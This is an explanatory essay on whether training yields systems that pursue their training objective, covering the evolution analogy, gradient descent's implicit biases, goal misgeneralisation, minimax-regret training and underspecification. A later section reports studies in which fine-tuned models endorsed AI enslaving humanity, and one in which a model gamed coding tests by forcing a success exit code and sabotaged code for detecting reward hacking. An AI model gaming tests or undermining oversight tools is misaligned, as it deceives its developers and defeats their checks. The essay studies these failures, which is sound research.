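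Yudkowsky distinguishes a thing from its cause and its consequences, which people often confuse when they talk about what something is "for". A cross-head screwdriver exists because a designer imagined it turning screws, but the designer's intention is not inside the screwdriver, which won't change its shape to fit a slotted screw. Likewise, the cause of a taste bud is a long history of ancestors who liked sugar, ate fruit and had children. The taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to circuits that make a person want more of the same food. Today it may lead the person to eat too much chocolate and have fewer children. The person contains the sensor and its connections but not the history that explains them, so a modern person's behaviour need not continue that history.

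Yudkowsky also rejects the idea that people do what would have spread their genes in a hunter-gatherer society. He argues that people don't work out what would have been best for their ancestors, and that some foods they eat now, such as chocolate, weren't available to hunter-gatherers.

### The argument from evolution to AI

Yudkowsky and others have used human evolution to argue that training an AI system towards an objective may not produce a system that pursues the objective. Laid out in steps, the argument is:

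1. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for inclusive fitness.
2. Humans don't pursue inclusive fitness.
3. Training a neural network resembles natural selection in the relevant ways.
4. So a trained system may not pursue the objective it was trained on.

Contraception is the usual evidence that humans don't value inclusive fitness above everything else. Nate Soares offers a thought experiment instead in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. Suppose someone could kill you now and use your atoms to make something that spreads your genes as effectively as possible. Anyone who valued inclusive fitness most should be delighted by this offer, but most people would be horrified.

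Much of the argument's current vocabulary comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019). A training procedure such as gradient descent searches for a network that scores well on a "base objective". Sometimes the network it finds is itself an optimiser, which searches for ways to achieve an objective of its own, called the "mesa-objective". The two objectives can differ because training selects networks for their behaviour on the training data, where networks with different objectives may behave alike. In the analogy with evolution, evolution is the outer search and a human being is the optimiser it found. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same comparison in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in arguing that AI companies won't get AIs with the goals they train for.

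A single counterexample would refute the universal claim that products pursue whatever the process that made them optimises for, and humans are a reasonable candidate. But Yudkowsky and Soares make a stronger claim. They think we should expect a mismatch by default from current AI training methods. One species is weak evidence for how often mismatches happen, particularly since humans have a single evolutionary history and evolution differs from AI training in many ways.

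On the other side, a character in the dialogue *The Standard Analogy* complains that, under the argument from natural selection, no one could ever legitimately say "We train for X and get X", although engineers routinely train networks for very specific tasks and get what they wanted. This doesn't settle the matter either, because success at a task shows that the network does X in the conditions where people have tried it, and the argument is about what it would do elsewhere. Experiments on trained networks provide more direct evidence about that than any analogy can.

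### Was fitness ever the target?

Sotala disputes the first step. He thinks "evolution optimised humans for fitness" is misleading shorthand, because selection acts on traits, and fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait.

Sotala gives the example of a moth breeder who likes pale moths. The breeder starts with 100 moths and a gene that has a pale version and a dark version. All 36 moths with two pale copies look pale enough to breed, as do 36 of the 48 with one of each and 8 of the 16 with two dark copies. If each of these 80 moths contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation, the 120 pale copies become 5,400 and the 80 dark copies become 2,600. Fitness here is the number of new copies per original copy, so it is 45 for the pale version and 32.5 for the dark version. These numbers measure how strongly the breeder favours paleness. It would be odd to say the breeder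 was optimising the moths for fitness, since whichever colour the breeder preferred would have had the higher fitness by definition.

*Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) examines four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and argues that under each, fitness can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. It argues that this is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

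In nature, Sotala continues, the favoured traits keep changing, and selection favours none of them throughout. When soot darkened English cities, dark peppered moths became common because birds overlooked them, and when the air became cleaner, pale ones returned. Some bacteria go through a longer cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills its competitors and takes over. Every survivor then has the antidote, so making the toxin wastes energy, and strains that stop making it do better. Once the toxin is gone, making the antidote wastes energy too, and the bacteria lose it. A strain that makes both can then take over again.

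The breeder example seems weaker than Sotala suggests, because the breeder's preference for pale moths comes first and determines which moths reproduce. The birds have no preference about the colour of the next generation. Dark moths spread in sooty cities because they survived to reproduce, and pale moths later spread for the same reason. Both episodes involve survival and reproduction, so singling these out isn't arbitrary. In any case, the argument doesn't need the word "target". Its first step could say that selection favoured a taste for sugar because people with that taste left more descendants, and that the taste has persisted where this is no longer true.

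Sotala's criticism of the second step is better. People have always limited their families, at least by infanticide and neglect, which contradicts the common story that evolution gave humans a desire for sex and that this reliably led to children until somebody invented contraception. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, for whom children are an asset. Sotala suggests that selection gave humans several desires, including the desire to have children and look after them, and a way of weighing these against other things. On this view, people in rich countries who have few children are still weighing their desires as their ancestors did.

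He concludes that evolution may even be weak evidence for optimism, because humans have largely kept the goals that selection gave them, and AI developers, unlike nature, can keep their selection criterion constant. But a constant criterion doesn't ensure that the product generalises as intended. The two-weight networks in the first section both met the same constant criterion perfectly and still disagreed about a new input.

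*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* makes the bolder objection that human intelligence has been an enormous success, judged by the number of descendants, with more than 8 billion people alive. If intelligent species commonly lost interest in reproducing, we should expect to find the ruins of their civilisations, and we don't. This is a fair reply to the claim that the mismatch has been a disaster for human numbers, but it doesn't address the second step, which is about what individuals pursue. A population can grow because its members like sex, love their children and invent vaccines, even if none of them cares about genes. Whether those motives will keep human numbers up in future is a separate question, and birth rates in many countries are now too low to maintain the population without immigration.

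### Whether the mismatch was a bad thing

Ecoffet and colleagues accept that humans pursue things other than fitness and argue that most of human value comes from this departure. They distinguish three levels in an open-ended search: the experimenter's ideal objective, the explicit incentives the experimenter actually builds into the search, and, if the search produces agents that learn, those agents' own incentives. As a thought experiment, they treat biological evolution as if its ideal objective had been to produce beneficial general intelligence. Its only explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which includes no explicit reward for being beneficial or intelligent. Human desires belong to the third level and are related to survival but separable from it.

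If humans had pursued reproduction above all else, they would have had no use for much of what they value on reflection, such as creativity, justice and deep intellectual engagement. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but they also used it to question their desires and build institutions with other purposes. So someone running an open-ended search might want its products to outgrow the incentives that produced them. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise that this conflicts with the usual approach in AI safety, which is to try to keep a system's incentives aligned with its designers'.

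Humans judge their own departure from what natural selection favored by human values. When a trained system departs from its objective, the system corresponds to humans and its developers correspond to natural selection, except that the developers care what happens. The human case shows that a departure can be good by the standards of the one who departs, but it gives developers no reason to expect that they would like the result.

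### What selection acts on

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Quintin Pope disputes the third step by rejecting any comparison between natural selection and training. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to many new areas and the methods that had kept it aligned stop working. People who predict it often point out that human abilities grew rapidly within a few thousand years, after evolution had improved them slowly for millions.

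Pope's central point is that evolution doesn't build finished minds. It adjusts genes, which set up a brain that then learns for a lifetime. He estimates that a brain which updates itself twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. In most species nearly all of this learning disappears when the animal dies. Once humans could pass on even a small part of theirs through culture, progress became far faster than genetic change. An AI developer could reproduce that jump only by

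- creating a learner inside the training process whose own objective makes no mention of human values,
- giving it about a billion times more optimisation than the outer process gets, and
- letting it run without supervision.

Pope thinks no sensible developer would do this. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights directly, so a person learning is the better comparison.

He also denies that humans are an example of a system that behaves differently after deployment. A modern person's brain has learned from modern life since birth; it wasn't trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. Ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs of the same system on different data, so it isn't surprising if they behave differently.

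This point is strong for learned values but weaker for the taste for sugar. When sugar was scarce, selection shaped the tongue's sensors and the circuits that reward eating, and babies are still born with much the same equipment. Selection fitted these genes to one set of conditions, and they now operate in another. Developers who reuse an old reward function in a new training run could face a similar problem.

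Other critics dispute Pope's account of the history and the conclusion he draws from it. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of his description of evolution misleading. That part includes his claim that genes are the only way for animals to transmit information to the next generation. Songbirds are a counterexample, since their young learn songs from adults. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects to his view that we should stop citing evolution as evidence once we understand why the human jump happened and see that the mechanism is absent from AI development. By that standard we would have to discard most arguments from past cases, since the mechanism is never quite the same.

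Evolution may still support a more limited lesson. CuriousApe11 (2023) asked in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* why people compare the two processes so often. In reply, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes agreed with Pope's main point, that evolution mostly designs a learning algorithm. But he thought evolution was still a perfectly good example of a general fact about learning algorithms, which is that a system trained with a reward function won't necessarily have the goal of maximising that reward, or even know what the reward function is. He added that anyone who finds evolution a distracting example can use others.

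### Selection as gradient ascent

Grimmer's *Direct From Darwin* gives the third step a mathematical form. Grimmer represents each organism's genes as a list of numbers, $\phi$, in a population that reproduces asexually. In each generation, organisms leave offspring in proportion to their fitness $F(\phi)$, and mutation adds a small random change to each offspring's numbers. Suppose the genes in some group of organisms follow a bell curve with mean $\phi_g$ and a small variance $V_g$. The mean in the next generation is then approximately

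$$\phi_{g+1} = \phi_g + V_g \nabla \log F(\phi_g).$$

The symbol $\nabla$ stands for the gradient, which points in the direction of steepest increase. The group's average genes therefore move uphill on the logarithm of fitness, just as gradient descent moves a network's weights downhill on the training error. The variance acts as the step size. If the slope is 0.2 and the variance is 0.5, the mean moves by 0.1. If all the organisms are identical, the variance is zero and the mean doesn't move. A lineage that starts from one individual doesn't move for a generation, until mutation supplies variation, and then moves faster as more accumulates.

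The approximation becomes inaccurate if the variance keeps growing, so Grimmer follows a randomly chosen part of the group at each step. This adds random noise to the path, which must have a particular size because any variance lost from the group being followed has to reappear as uncertainty about which part was chosen. The environment may also change between generations, so each step can follow a different slope, much as a network's training steps use different batches of data. Grimmer proves that, with the right noise added, ordinary stochastic gradient descent and several more advanced methods faithfully simulate evolution. Adam, a popular method that also carries momentum from earlier steps, needs a small modification first.

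The proof assumes that an organism's fitness doesn't depend on how common other types are, which excludes the trees and bushes. It also assumes that offspring inherit their genes intact apart from mutation, which excludes the sickle-cell population. Where it applies, it describes the path that a group's average genes take as they change. This supports the claim that selection and gradient descent are similar kinds of search, but the claim about goals needs other evidence because the proof has no term for what an organism wants.

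Grimmer's companion paper, *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground*, makes the comparison less favourable to the argument from evolution. It models a brain as a network that learns during its lifetime, with starting weights and a learning rule set by genes. Lifetime learning is the inner loop, and selection is an outer loop that adjusts the weights and rule between lifetimes. If every mistake in childhood carries a small risk of death, fitness is the product of the chances of surviving each stage. A slow learner whose chances over three stages are 80%, 90% and 99% survives childhood 71% of the time. A faster learner with chances of 90%, 98% and 99% survives 87% of the time, although both end up equally competent. Selection therefore favours brains that learn quickly as well as those that learn well in the end.

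This is the same division between genes and learning that Pope insists on. In Grimmer's model, selection follows a gradient over starting points and learning rules. A standard training run instead begins from random weights, uses a learning rule that engineers wrote, and adjusts the weights of the network people will use. The analogy with evolution would be closer if a developer also trained the starting weights and the learning rule over many simulated lifetimes. Charlie Steiner, who answered the same question as Byrnes, thinks future AI systems might do a lot of this.

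## Gradient descent and the networks it produces

Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights directly, so trained networks should be easier to reason about than animals. Mathematicians have proved some exact results about where gradient descent ends up, but most of these concern the weights or the training error, while safety claims usually concern how a network behaves on inputs that training never covered.

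### A weight that never moves

Suppose a network turns an input $(x_1, x_2)$ into $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$, and the only training example is the input (1, 0) with target 2. The training error is $(w_1 - 2)^2$. It doesn't depend on $w_2$, so gradient descent never changes $w_2$. If the weights start at (0, 0), they converge to (2, 0). If they start at (0, 5), they converge to (2, 5). Both networks have zero training error, but for the input (1, 1) the first outputs 2 and the second outputs 7.

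With more examples, every step still changes a linear network's weights by a combination of the training inputs, so it can't move them in a direction at right angles to all of those inputs. In linear regression, gradient descent therefore always converges to the zero-error weights closest to the starting point, provided that zero error is possible and the steps are small enough. From a start at zero, these are the zero-error weights with the smallest sum of squares. Researchers call this an implicit bias because gradient descent selects one of many solutions by a preference that isn't in the objective.

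The guarantee depends on the update rule. Suppose the training example is the input (2, 1) with target 5. Starting with both weights at zero, gradient descent moves them in proportion to the input and reaches (2, 1). A simplified version of Adam uses only the sign of each slope, so it moves both weights by the same amount and reaches (1.67, 1.67). Both networks fit the example exactly, but for the input (0, 1) they output 1 and 1.67.

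*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) proved a counterpart for classification. The classifier computes the same kind of weighted sum and outputs "yes" if the sum is positive. The data are separable if some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. Usually many choices do, and the maximum-margin choice is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest example. With the standard losses, gradient descent turns the weights towards the maximum-margin direction from any starting point. These losses keep falling as the sums grow, so the weights grow without limit. The examples nearest the boundary then have exponentially larger losses than the others, and they come to determine the direction of every step.

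This seems to remove the dependence on the starting point only in the limit. Suppose the one training example is the input (1, 0) with the label "yes", and the weights start at (0, −5). The second weight still never changes. The first weight grows, so the network classifies the training example correctly after one step, but it outputs "no" for (1, 1) until the first weight passes 5. With the usual logistic loss and a step size of 1, that takes about 150 steps. If the second weight starts at −20, it takes about 485 million steps.

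Soudry and colleagues proved that this slowness is general. The distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They also stress that using Adam instead of gradient descent changes the bias. Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li proved a weaker form of the result for some deep networks in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2020).

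The textbook-style *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats minimum norm and maximum margin as playing the same role, picking one predictor out of the infinitely many with zero training error. A wide margin is useful in practice because a small disturbance to a training input can't change the answer. But whether "yes" is the right answer to (1, 1) depends on what people want from the classifier, which one example at (1, 0) doesn't show.

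### Quantities that training conserves

Like the processes in earlier sections, gradient descent has some inductive invariants, which hold at the start and survive every step. For example, suppose a network with two weights in a row, $u$ and $v$, turns the input $x$ into $uvx$, and we train it to output 20 for the input 1. Let $g$ be the slope of the error with respect to the output. A small step of size $\eta$ then changes $u$ by $-\eta g v$ and $v$ by $-\eta g u$. To a first approximation, both $u^2$ and $v^2$ change by $-2\eta g u v$, so the difference $u^2 - v^2$ stays the same.

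If the weights start at (3, 0), the difference between their squares is 9, and training ends at (5, 4), because 5 × 4 is 20 and 25 − 16 is 9. If they start at (1, 1), the difference is 0, and training ends with both weights at about 4.47.

*Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models* (Du, Hu and Lee, 2018) proves that, for every neuron in a large class of deep networks, the sum of the squares of the incoming weights minus the sum of the squares of the outgoing weights stays constant during training. The result is exact for gradient flow, an idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps. It helps to explain why training works, because layers that start with small weights stay similar in size to one another, and very uneven layers would make the error surface hard to descend.

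Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré looked for other such quantities in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023). They counted a quantity as conserved only if it stays constant for every possible set of training data, and they found no new ones in the networks they examined. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025), by the same researchers, extends the analysis to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. It also shows that ordinary training with finite steps conserves these quantities approximately, with an error that scales with the square of the step size. In the example above, each step multiplies $u^2 - v^2$ by exactly $1 - \eta^2 g^2$.

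Not every component or update rule has a conservation law. In *Conservation Laws for Modern Neural Architectures* (2026), Tran, Bui and colleagues proved that feedforward blocks with two common activation functions, GELU and SiLU, have no conserved quantities, while blocks with the newer SwiGLU design do. For the simplified Adam, Marcotte and her co-authors found no conserved quantity in either of the small networks they tested, except when each layer had a single weight.

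Even where these laws hold, they rarely bear on safety. The networks with weights (5, 4) and (4.47, 4.47) have different conserved values, but both compute $20x$, so they behave identically. This happens because many conserved quantities come from changes to the weights that don't affect the output, such as doubling $u$ and halving $v$. Also, a quantity that stays constant for every set of training data has the same value whether developers train the network on medical advice or on instructions for poisoning people, so it can't show which of these the network learned.

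### Close to the optimum in score, far away in behaviour

Developers choose the objective, but they can't conclude that a network is safe just because the objective's optimum is safe and training approaches it. Training brings the score close to its best value, which doesn't guarantee that the behaviour is close to the best behaviour. The networks with weights (2, 0) and (2, 5) were both exactly at the optimum, yet their outputs for (1, 1) differed by 5.

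The best-known experimental example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, dodges enemies and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the agent was rewarded only for collecting the coin. The coin was at the right-hand end of every training level, so running to the right-hand end earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the trained agent often dodged the enemies competently but missed the coin and carried on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue an unintended goal.

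The failures became rarer as the researchers placed the coin at random in a larger share of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

Varied levels make the intended behaviour score better than running to the end, but the advantage may be tiny. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) works this out for a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. Suppose the cheese is in the top-left corner in 99% of training mazes, and the mouse gets a reward of 1 for finding it. A mouse that looks for cheese averages 1, and a mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training gets only within 0.01 of the best possible average, it may produce either mouse. In new mazes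 where the cheese is in the corner only 10% of the time, the corner-seeking mouse averages 0.1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the general version. If the situations that separate the two goals make up no more of the training data than the shortfall from optimal performance that training tolerates, some nearly optimal policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) pursues the wrong goal. The theorem shows only that such a policy exists. Whether training finds it depends on the implicit bias of the network and the update rule, which nobody can yet calculate for systems of this kind.

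### Training against the worst case

Rare mazes barely affect an average, so one remedy is to change the objective. A policy's regret in a maze is the best reward any policy could get there minus the reward this policy gets. Minimax regret means minimizing the largest regret over all mazes. The corner-seeking mouse has a regret of 1 in any maze with the cheese elsewhere, however rare such mazes are.

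Under this objective, near-optimality does constrain behaviour. If a policy can see which maze it is in, it can achieve zero regret in every maze. A policy within 0.01 of the optimum therefore has a regret of at most 0.01 in every maze, so its average regret is also at most 0.01 over any mixture of mazes it might meet later. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that a policy that is nearly optimal for minimax regret can't misgeneralise within the space of mazes the designers specified.

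Maximising the worst reward cannot distinguish between policies when some mazes have no route to the goal, because every policy earns nothing in those mazes. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, prove that minimising the worst regret avoids this problem when the rewards for success and failure are clearly different. Suppose reaching the goal earns between 0.6 and 1, depending on speed, and failing earns 0. A policy that succeeds wherever success is possible never has a regret above 0.4, while a policy that fails in even one solvable maze has a regret of at least 0.6 there. If a policy of the first kind exists, minimax regret will therefore choose one.

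Nobody can check every maze for every policy, so Dennis and colleagues estimate regret by training three networks together, in a method they call PAIRED. An adversary builds mazes, and two agents try to solve them: the protagonist, which is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist. The estimate of regret is the antagonist's reward minus the protagonist's. The adversary and antagonist learn to increase it, and the protagonist learns to reduce it. An impossible maze gives the adversary no reward because both agents fail, so the best maze for the adversary is one that only the antagonist can solve.

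"Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design" proves that PAIRED's protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if the three networks reach an equilibrium in which the protagonist can't do better by changing its policy and the other two can't do better even by changing theirs together. Training several networks against one another may never converge, as the paper acknowledges. In the experiments, the protagonists solved 40% of trials in one difficult maze designed by a person and 18% in another. Agents trained on random mazes solved neither, and agents trained on mazes chosen to minimize their reward solved 10% and 0%. PAIRED did much better than the other methods tested, but its protagonists still failed 60% and 82% of the time in solvable mazes, far short of a policy that always succeeds where it can.

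Abdel Sadek and colleagues report the same pattern for goals. Training methods based on regret led to less misgeneralisation than training on random levels, but they didn't always find a minimax-regret policy. Their theorem also assumes that developers can train in the rare situations that distinguish the goals, and that the reward is correct there, though developers are likely to get the reward wrong in situations they seldom think about.

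The theorem transfers a property of the optimum to every policy near it, where "near" means having low worst-case regret. To use it, a developer has to show that the particular agent has low worst-case regret. Training the agent with an algorithm that aims for low regret doesn't show this, so the developer must search for mazes in which the finished agent does badly.

### Inferring a world model from competence

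Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent good enough at a wide range of tasks must have learned an accurate model of its environment, whatever its architecture and however it was trained. A world model here is a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

The proof recovers these estimates from the agent's choices. Suppose pulling a lever opens a door with some unknown probability. We offer the agent a choice between two goals, "the door opens at most 50 times in 100 pulls" and "the door opens more than 50 times in 100 pulls", and set up the task so that its first action reveals its choice. We then repeat the offer with thresholds of 60, 70 and so on. If a competent agent switches goals at about 70, the probability is about 0.7. An agent without this information somewhere in its policy would choose the less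 likely goal too often to count as competent.

The theorem gives a limit on the error. Suppose that for every goal made up of at most $n$ successive sub-goals, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. If an event has probability $P$, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

If an agent is perfect at goals with 51 sub-goals, we can use its choices to estimate the probability of an event, and for a probability of 0.5 the error is at most 0.1. The same limit holds for an agent with half the best possible success rate on goals with 101 sub-goals. For an event with a probability of 1 in 1,000, though, the estimate from the first agent could be wrong by more than 0.006, over six times the true value. A very capable agent may therefore know almost nothing about how likely a rare accident is. Richens and colleagues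 also prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, we can learn nothing about these probabilities from its choices, even if it is perfect.

The original result assumes a finite environment with fixed rules that the agent can observe completely, which excludes most of the real world. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), relaxes this. Applying the result also requires showing that the agent is competent, which in practice people do by testing it on a sample of tasks and generalising.

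Competence is a useful premise because people can measure it in the product. But we can't infer from this argument which goals a system will pursue when nobody assigns it any, since an accurate model of a hospital would be as useful for sabotaging the hospital as for running it.

### The same recipe with a different seed

If a training procedure determined a behaviour, every run would produce it. McCoy, Min and Linzen tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) by fine-tuning the language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs used the same data and pretrained weights, and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

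On the standard test, which resembled the training data, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Any two runs gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average, and every run got the same 526 of the 9,815 questions wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then used questions that a network gets wrong if it takes the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses words from the first. For instance, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On questions that swapped subject and object like this, the worst network got none right and the best got 66.2%, where guessing would have got 50%. The standard test could not have shown which of the 100 networks relied on the shortcut. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), later work found that the networks lay in separate valleys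 of the error surface depending on whether they used the shortcut.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere. In one of their cases, models for detecting eye disease performed alike on the standard test but differed on images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

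They explain the idea with an epidemic. Suppose that in one disease each infected person infects 0.3 others a day and 10% of the infected recover each day, while in another the figures are 0.25 and 5%. Early on, cases of both grow by 20% a day, so early data can't distinguish them. But if nobody intervenes, the standard model predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak of the first epidemic and 48% at the peak of the second.

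Repeated runs can also look more different than they are. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each. The smaller model's test error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the estimate fell to 0.21 points after allowing for luck with the particular test questions. For the larger model it fell only from 2.24 to 2.08, so those runs did differ in quality.

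Researchers have found similar variation in newer systems. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) trained a speech-transcribing language model six times from the same starting weights, with a different seed each time, so the runs differed only in the order of the data and in which units the training randomly switched off. On held-out recordings from the same collection as the training data, the runs' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection, Common Voice, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the run that did best on the first collection did worst.

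*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that had compared training recipes by running each one once. When the researchers repeated a recipe with new seeds, the variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that people usually report. Some improvements they had attributed to better recipes were therefore too small to distinguish from chance.

All of this concerns fine-tuning. Developers can rarely afford to repeat the full training of a large model, so the most capable systems usually have only one training run each, with no direct measurement of how different another run might have been.

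### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the new data don't cover. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a request for code with insecure code and doesn't mention the security holes. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity or giving dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. The journal version, which *Nature* published in January 2026, reports rates of up to 50% for some models.

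In a control experiment, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users asked for it with a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. A model fine-tuned on these examples did not become broadly misaligned. Both models had learned to write insecure code, so the difference came from what the requests implied about an assistant that would write it.

Even the affected models answered most questions normally, and some questions drew many more bad answers than others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They tried several learning schedules but found no convincing case in which a model fitted the same narrow data equally well and stayed better aligned. They could also partly predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answers to particular questions would be from the internal activity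 those questions produced in the model before the narrow fine-tuning. The earlier model therefore seems to explain much of what looks like arbitrary spillover.

Anthropic found a similar effect with reinforcement learning in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's real training runs that they knew allowed such cheating. One trick was to make the program exit early with a code that signals success, so that the tests appeared to pass. Earning the reward without doing the task is called reward hacking.

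As the model learned to cheat, it also did worse on tests of other kinds of misconduct. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Ordinary safety training on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it was still misaligned when it worked as an agent.

They then changed the training prompt to tell the model that reward hacking was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its misalignment on other tests was 75–90% lower. The reward and the rewarded behaviour were practically the same in both versions, but one line of text changed what the model learned from them. A plausible explanation is that in the text the model originally learned from, people who cheat against instructions are often dishonest in other ways, whereas people who do as they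 are told are not.

This makes it harder to infer a system's character from a list of the behaviours that training rewarded, but it also gives developers an easy way to influence that character. The evidence comes from one company's models, which had help discovering the cheats, and inoculation reduced the misalignment without eliminating it.

### Predicting from the reward

Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that people misunderstand what reward does. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, after an agent takes an action $a$ in a situation $s$ and receives the reward $R$, the weights $\theta$ change by

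$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gave to that action. The gradient is the direction that makes the action more likely, and the reward determines how far the weights move in it. Reward therefore strengthens whatever computation led to the action. In CoinRun, the update after a successful run is the same whether the computation behind it responded to the coin or to the wall next to it, provided that both computations depend on the weights in the same way. And an action that would earn an enormous reward has no effect on the weights if the agent never tries it.

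Turner concludes that we shouldn't assume a trained agent wants reward. He is right that the update rule doesn't imply it, and Byrnes made the same point about learning algorithms in the debate over evolution, but the update rule doesn't rule it out either. When the tasks are varied enough, a network that works out how each one is scored may earn more reward than a network with fixed habits, and training would then strengthen that ability. Anthropic's model learned to exploit the tests because exploiting them earned reward. Turner's account fits this result as well, since the reward strengthened cheats the model had already tried. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model cared about reward or had just learned to cheat on tests.

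People who are more optimistic about prediction can leave that question open and point out that training is often very regular, whatever the agent wants. The 100 BERTs shared hundreds of mistakes, and their results were reasonably consistent on five of the six main categories in the harder test. In CoinRun, misgeneralisation became rarer as the levels became more varied, as the researchers expected. Zhang and colleagues found traces of a model's later misalignment in its earlier activity. Someone who knows the data, the starting model and the instructions can often make a good guess about the outcome.

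Forecasts based on these regularities are more reliable when people have observed similar runs in similar conditions. Six runs of the speech model gave practically identical results on familiar recordings, so a prediction for a seventh would have been excellent there. On Common Voice, the same six runs would have supported only a rough range for the seventh, and nobody could have known this without testing them on it.

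Varied training data, inoculation and regret-based objectives have all made good outcomes more likely in experiments so far, but nobody has yet given a probability that the next run using any of them will turn out well. To calculate one as the Seldonian test does, a developer would need independent test cases from deployment conditions and a measure of misalignment that could detect a model that behaves well in conversations but sabotages code elsewhere.

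## Guarantees fixed before training begins

The outputs of the first section's toy network, $w_1x + w_2$, lie on a straight line whatever the weights are, so we can know this without predicting what training will do. A property that holds for every setting of the weights holds before training, after each step and after any later fine-tuning. It also holds if the weights are random or chosen by a saboteur. It can fail only if someone changes a part of the system other than the weights. Engineers can build such properties into a system.

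### Ranges and symmetries

Suppose a network suggests insulin doses, and the pump must never deliver more than 10 units at once. If $y$ is the network's raw output, the system can deliver

$$\min(\max(0, y),\, 10).$$

If the dose is the raw output $y$ clipped to between 0 and 10, it always stays in that range, however training changes $y$. A raw output of 250 becomes 10, and −3 becomes 0. The last step of a language model applies a smoother constraint, turning any list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. These are always valid probabilities, even if they are badly wrong.

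Symmetries can also hold for all weights. When we trained $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ to output 2 for the input (1, 1), both runs broke the rule that the order of the inputs shouldn't matter, and only their average obeyed it. An engineer who knows the rule in advance can give both inputs the same weight, so that the network computes $w(x_1 + x_2)$. Training then reaches $w = 1$, and the output is 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The two outputs would also be equal for any other $w$.

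Another method, which works for any network $g$, is to run $g$ on both orderings of the input and output the average, $\tfrac12\big(g(x_1, x_2) + g(x_2, x_1)\big)$. Swapping the inputs only swaps the two terms, so the average stays the same. To make a classifier ignore quarter turns of an image, the system averages over four runs, one for each rotation, which takes four times as long as a single run.

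If the engineer builds in a symmetry that the task doesn't have, training can't correct the mistake. For example, a network that always gives the same output for an image and its 180-degree rotation can't tell a 6 from a 9.

### Layers that cannot amplify a change

Attackers can often change an image classifier's answer by altering the image too slightly for people to notice. One defence limits how much each layer can amplify a change. A layer has bound $L$ if moving its input by a distance $d$ never moves its output by more than $Ld$. The smallest such $L$ is the layer's Lipschitz constant.

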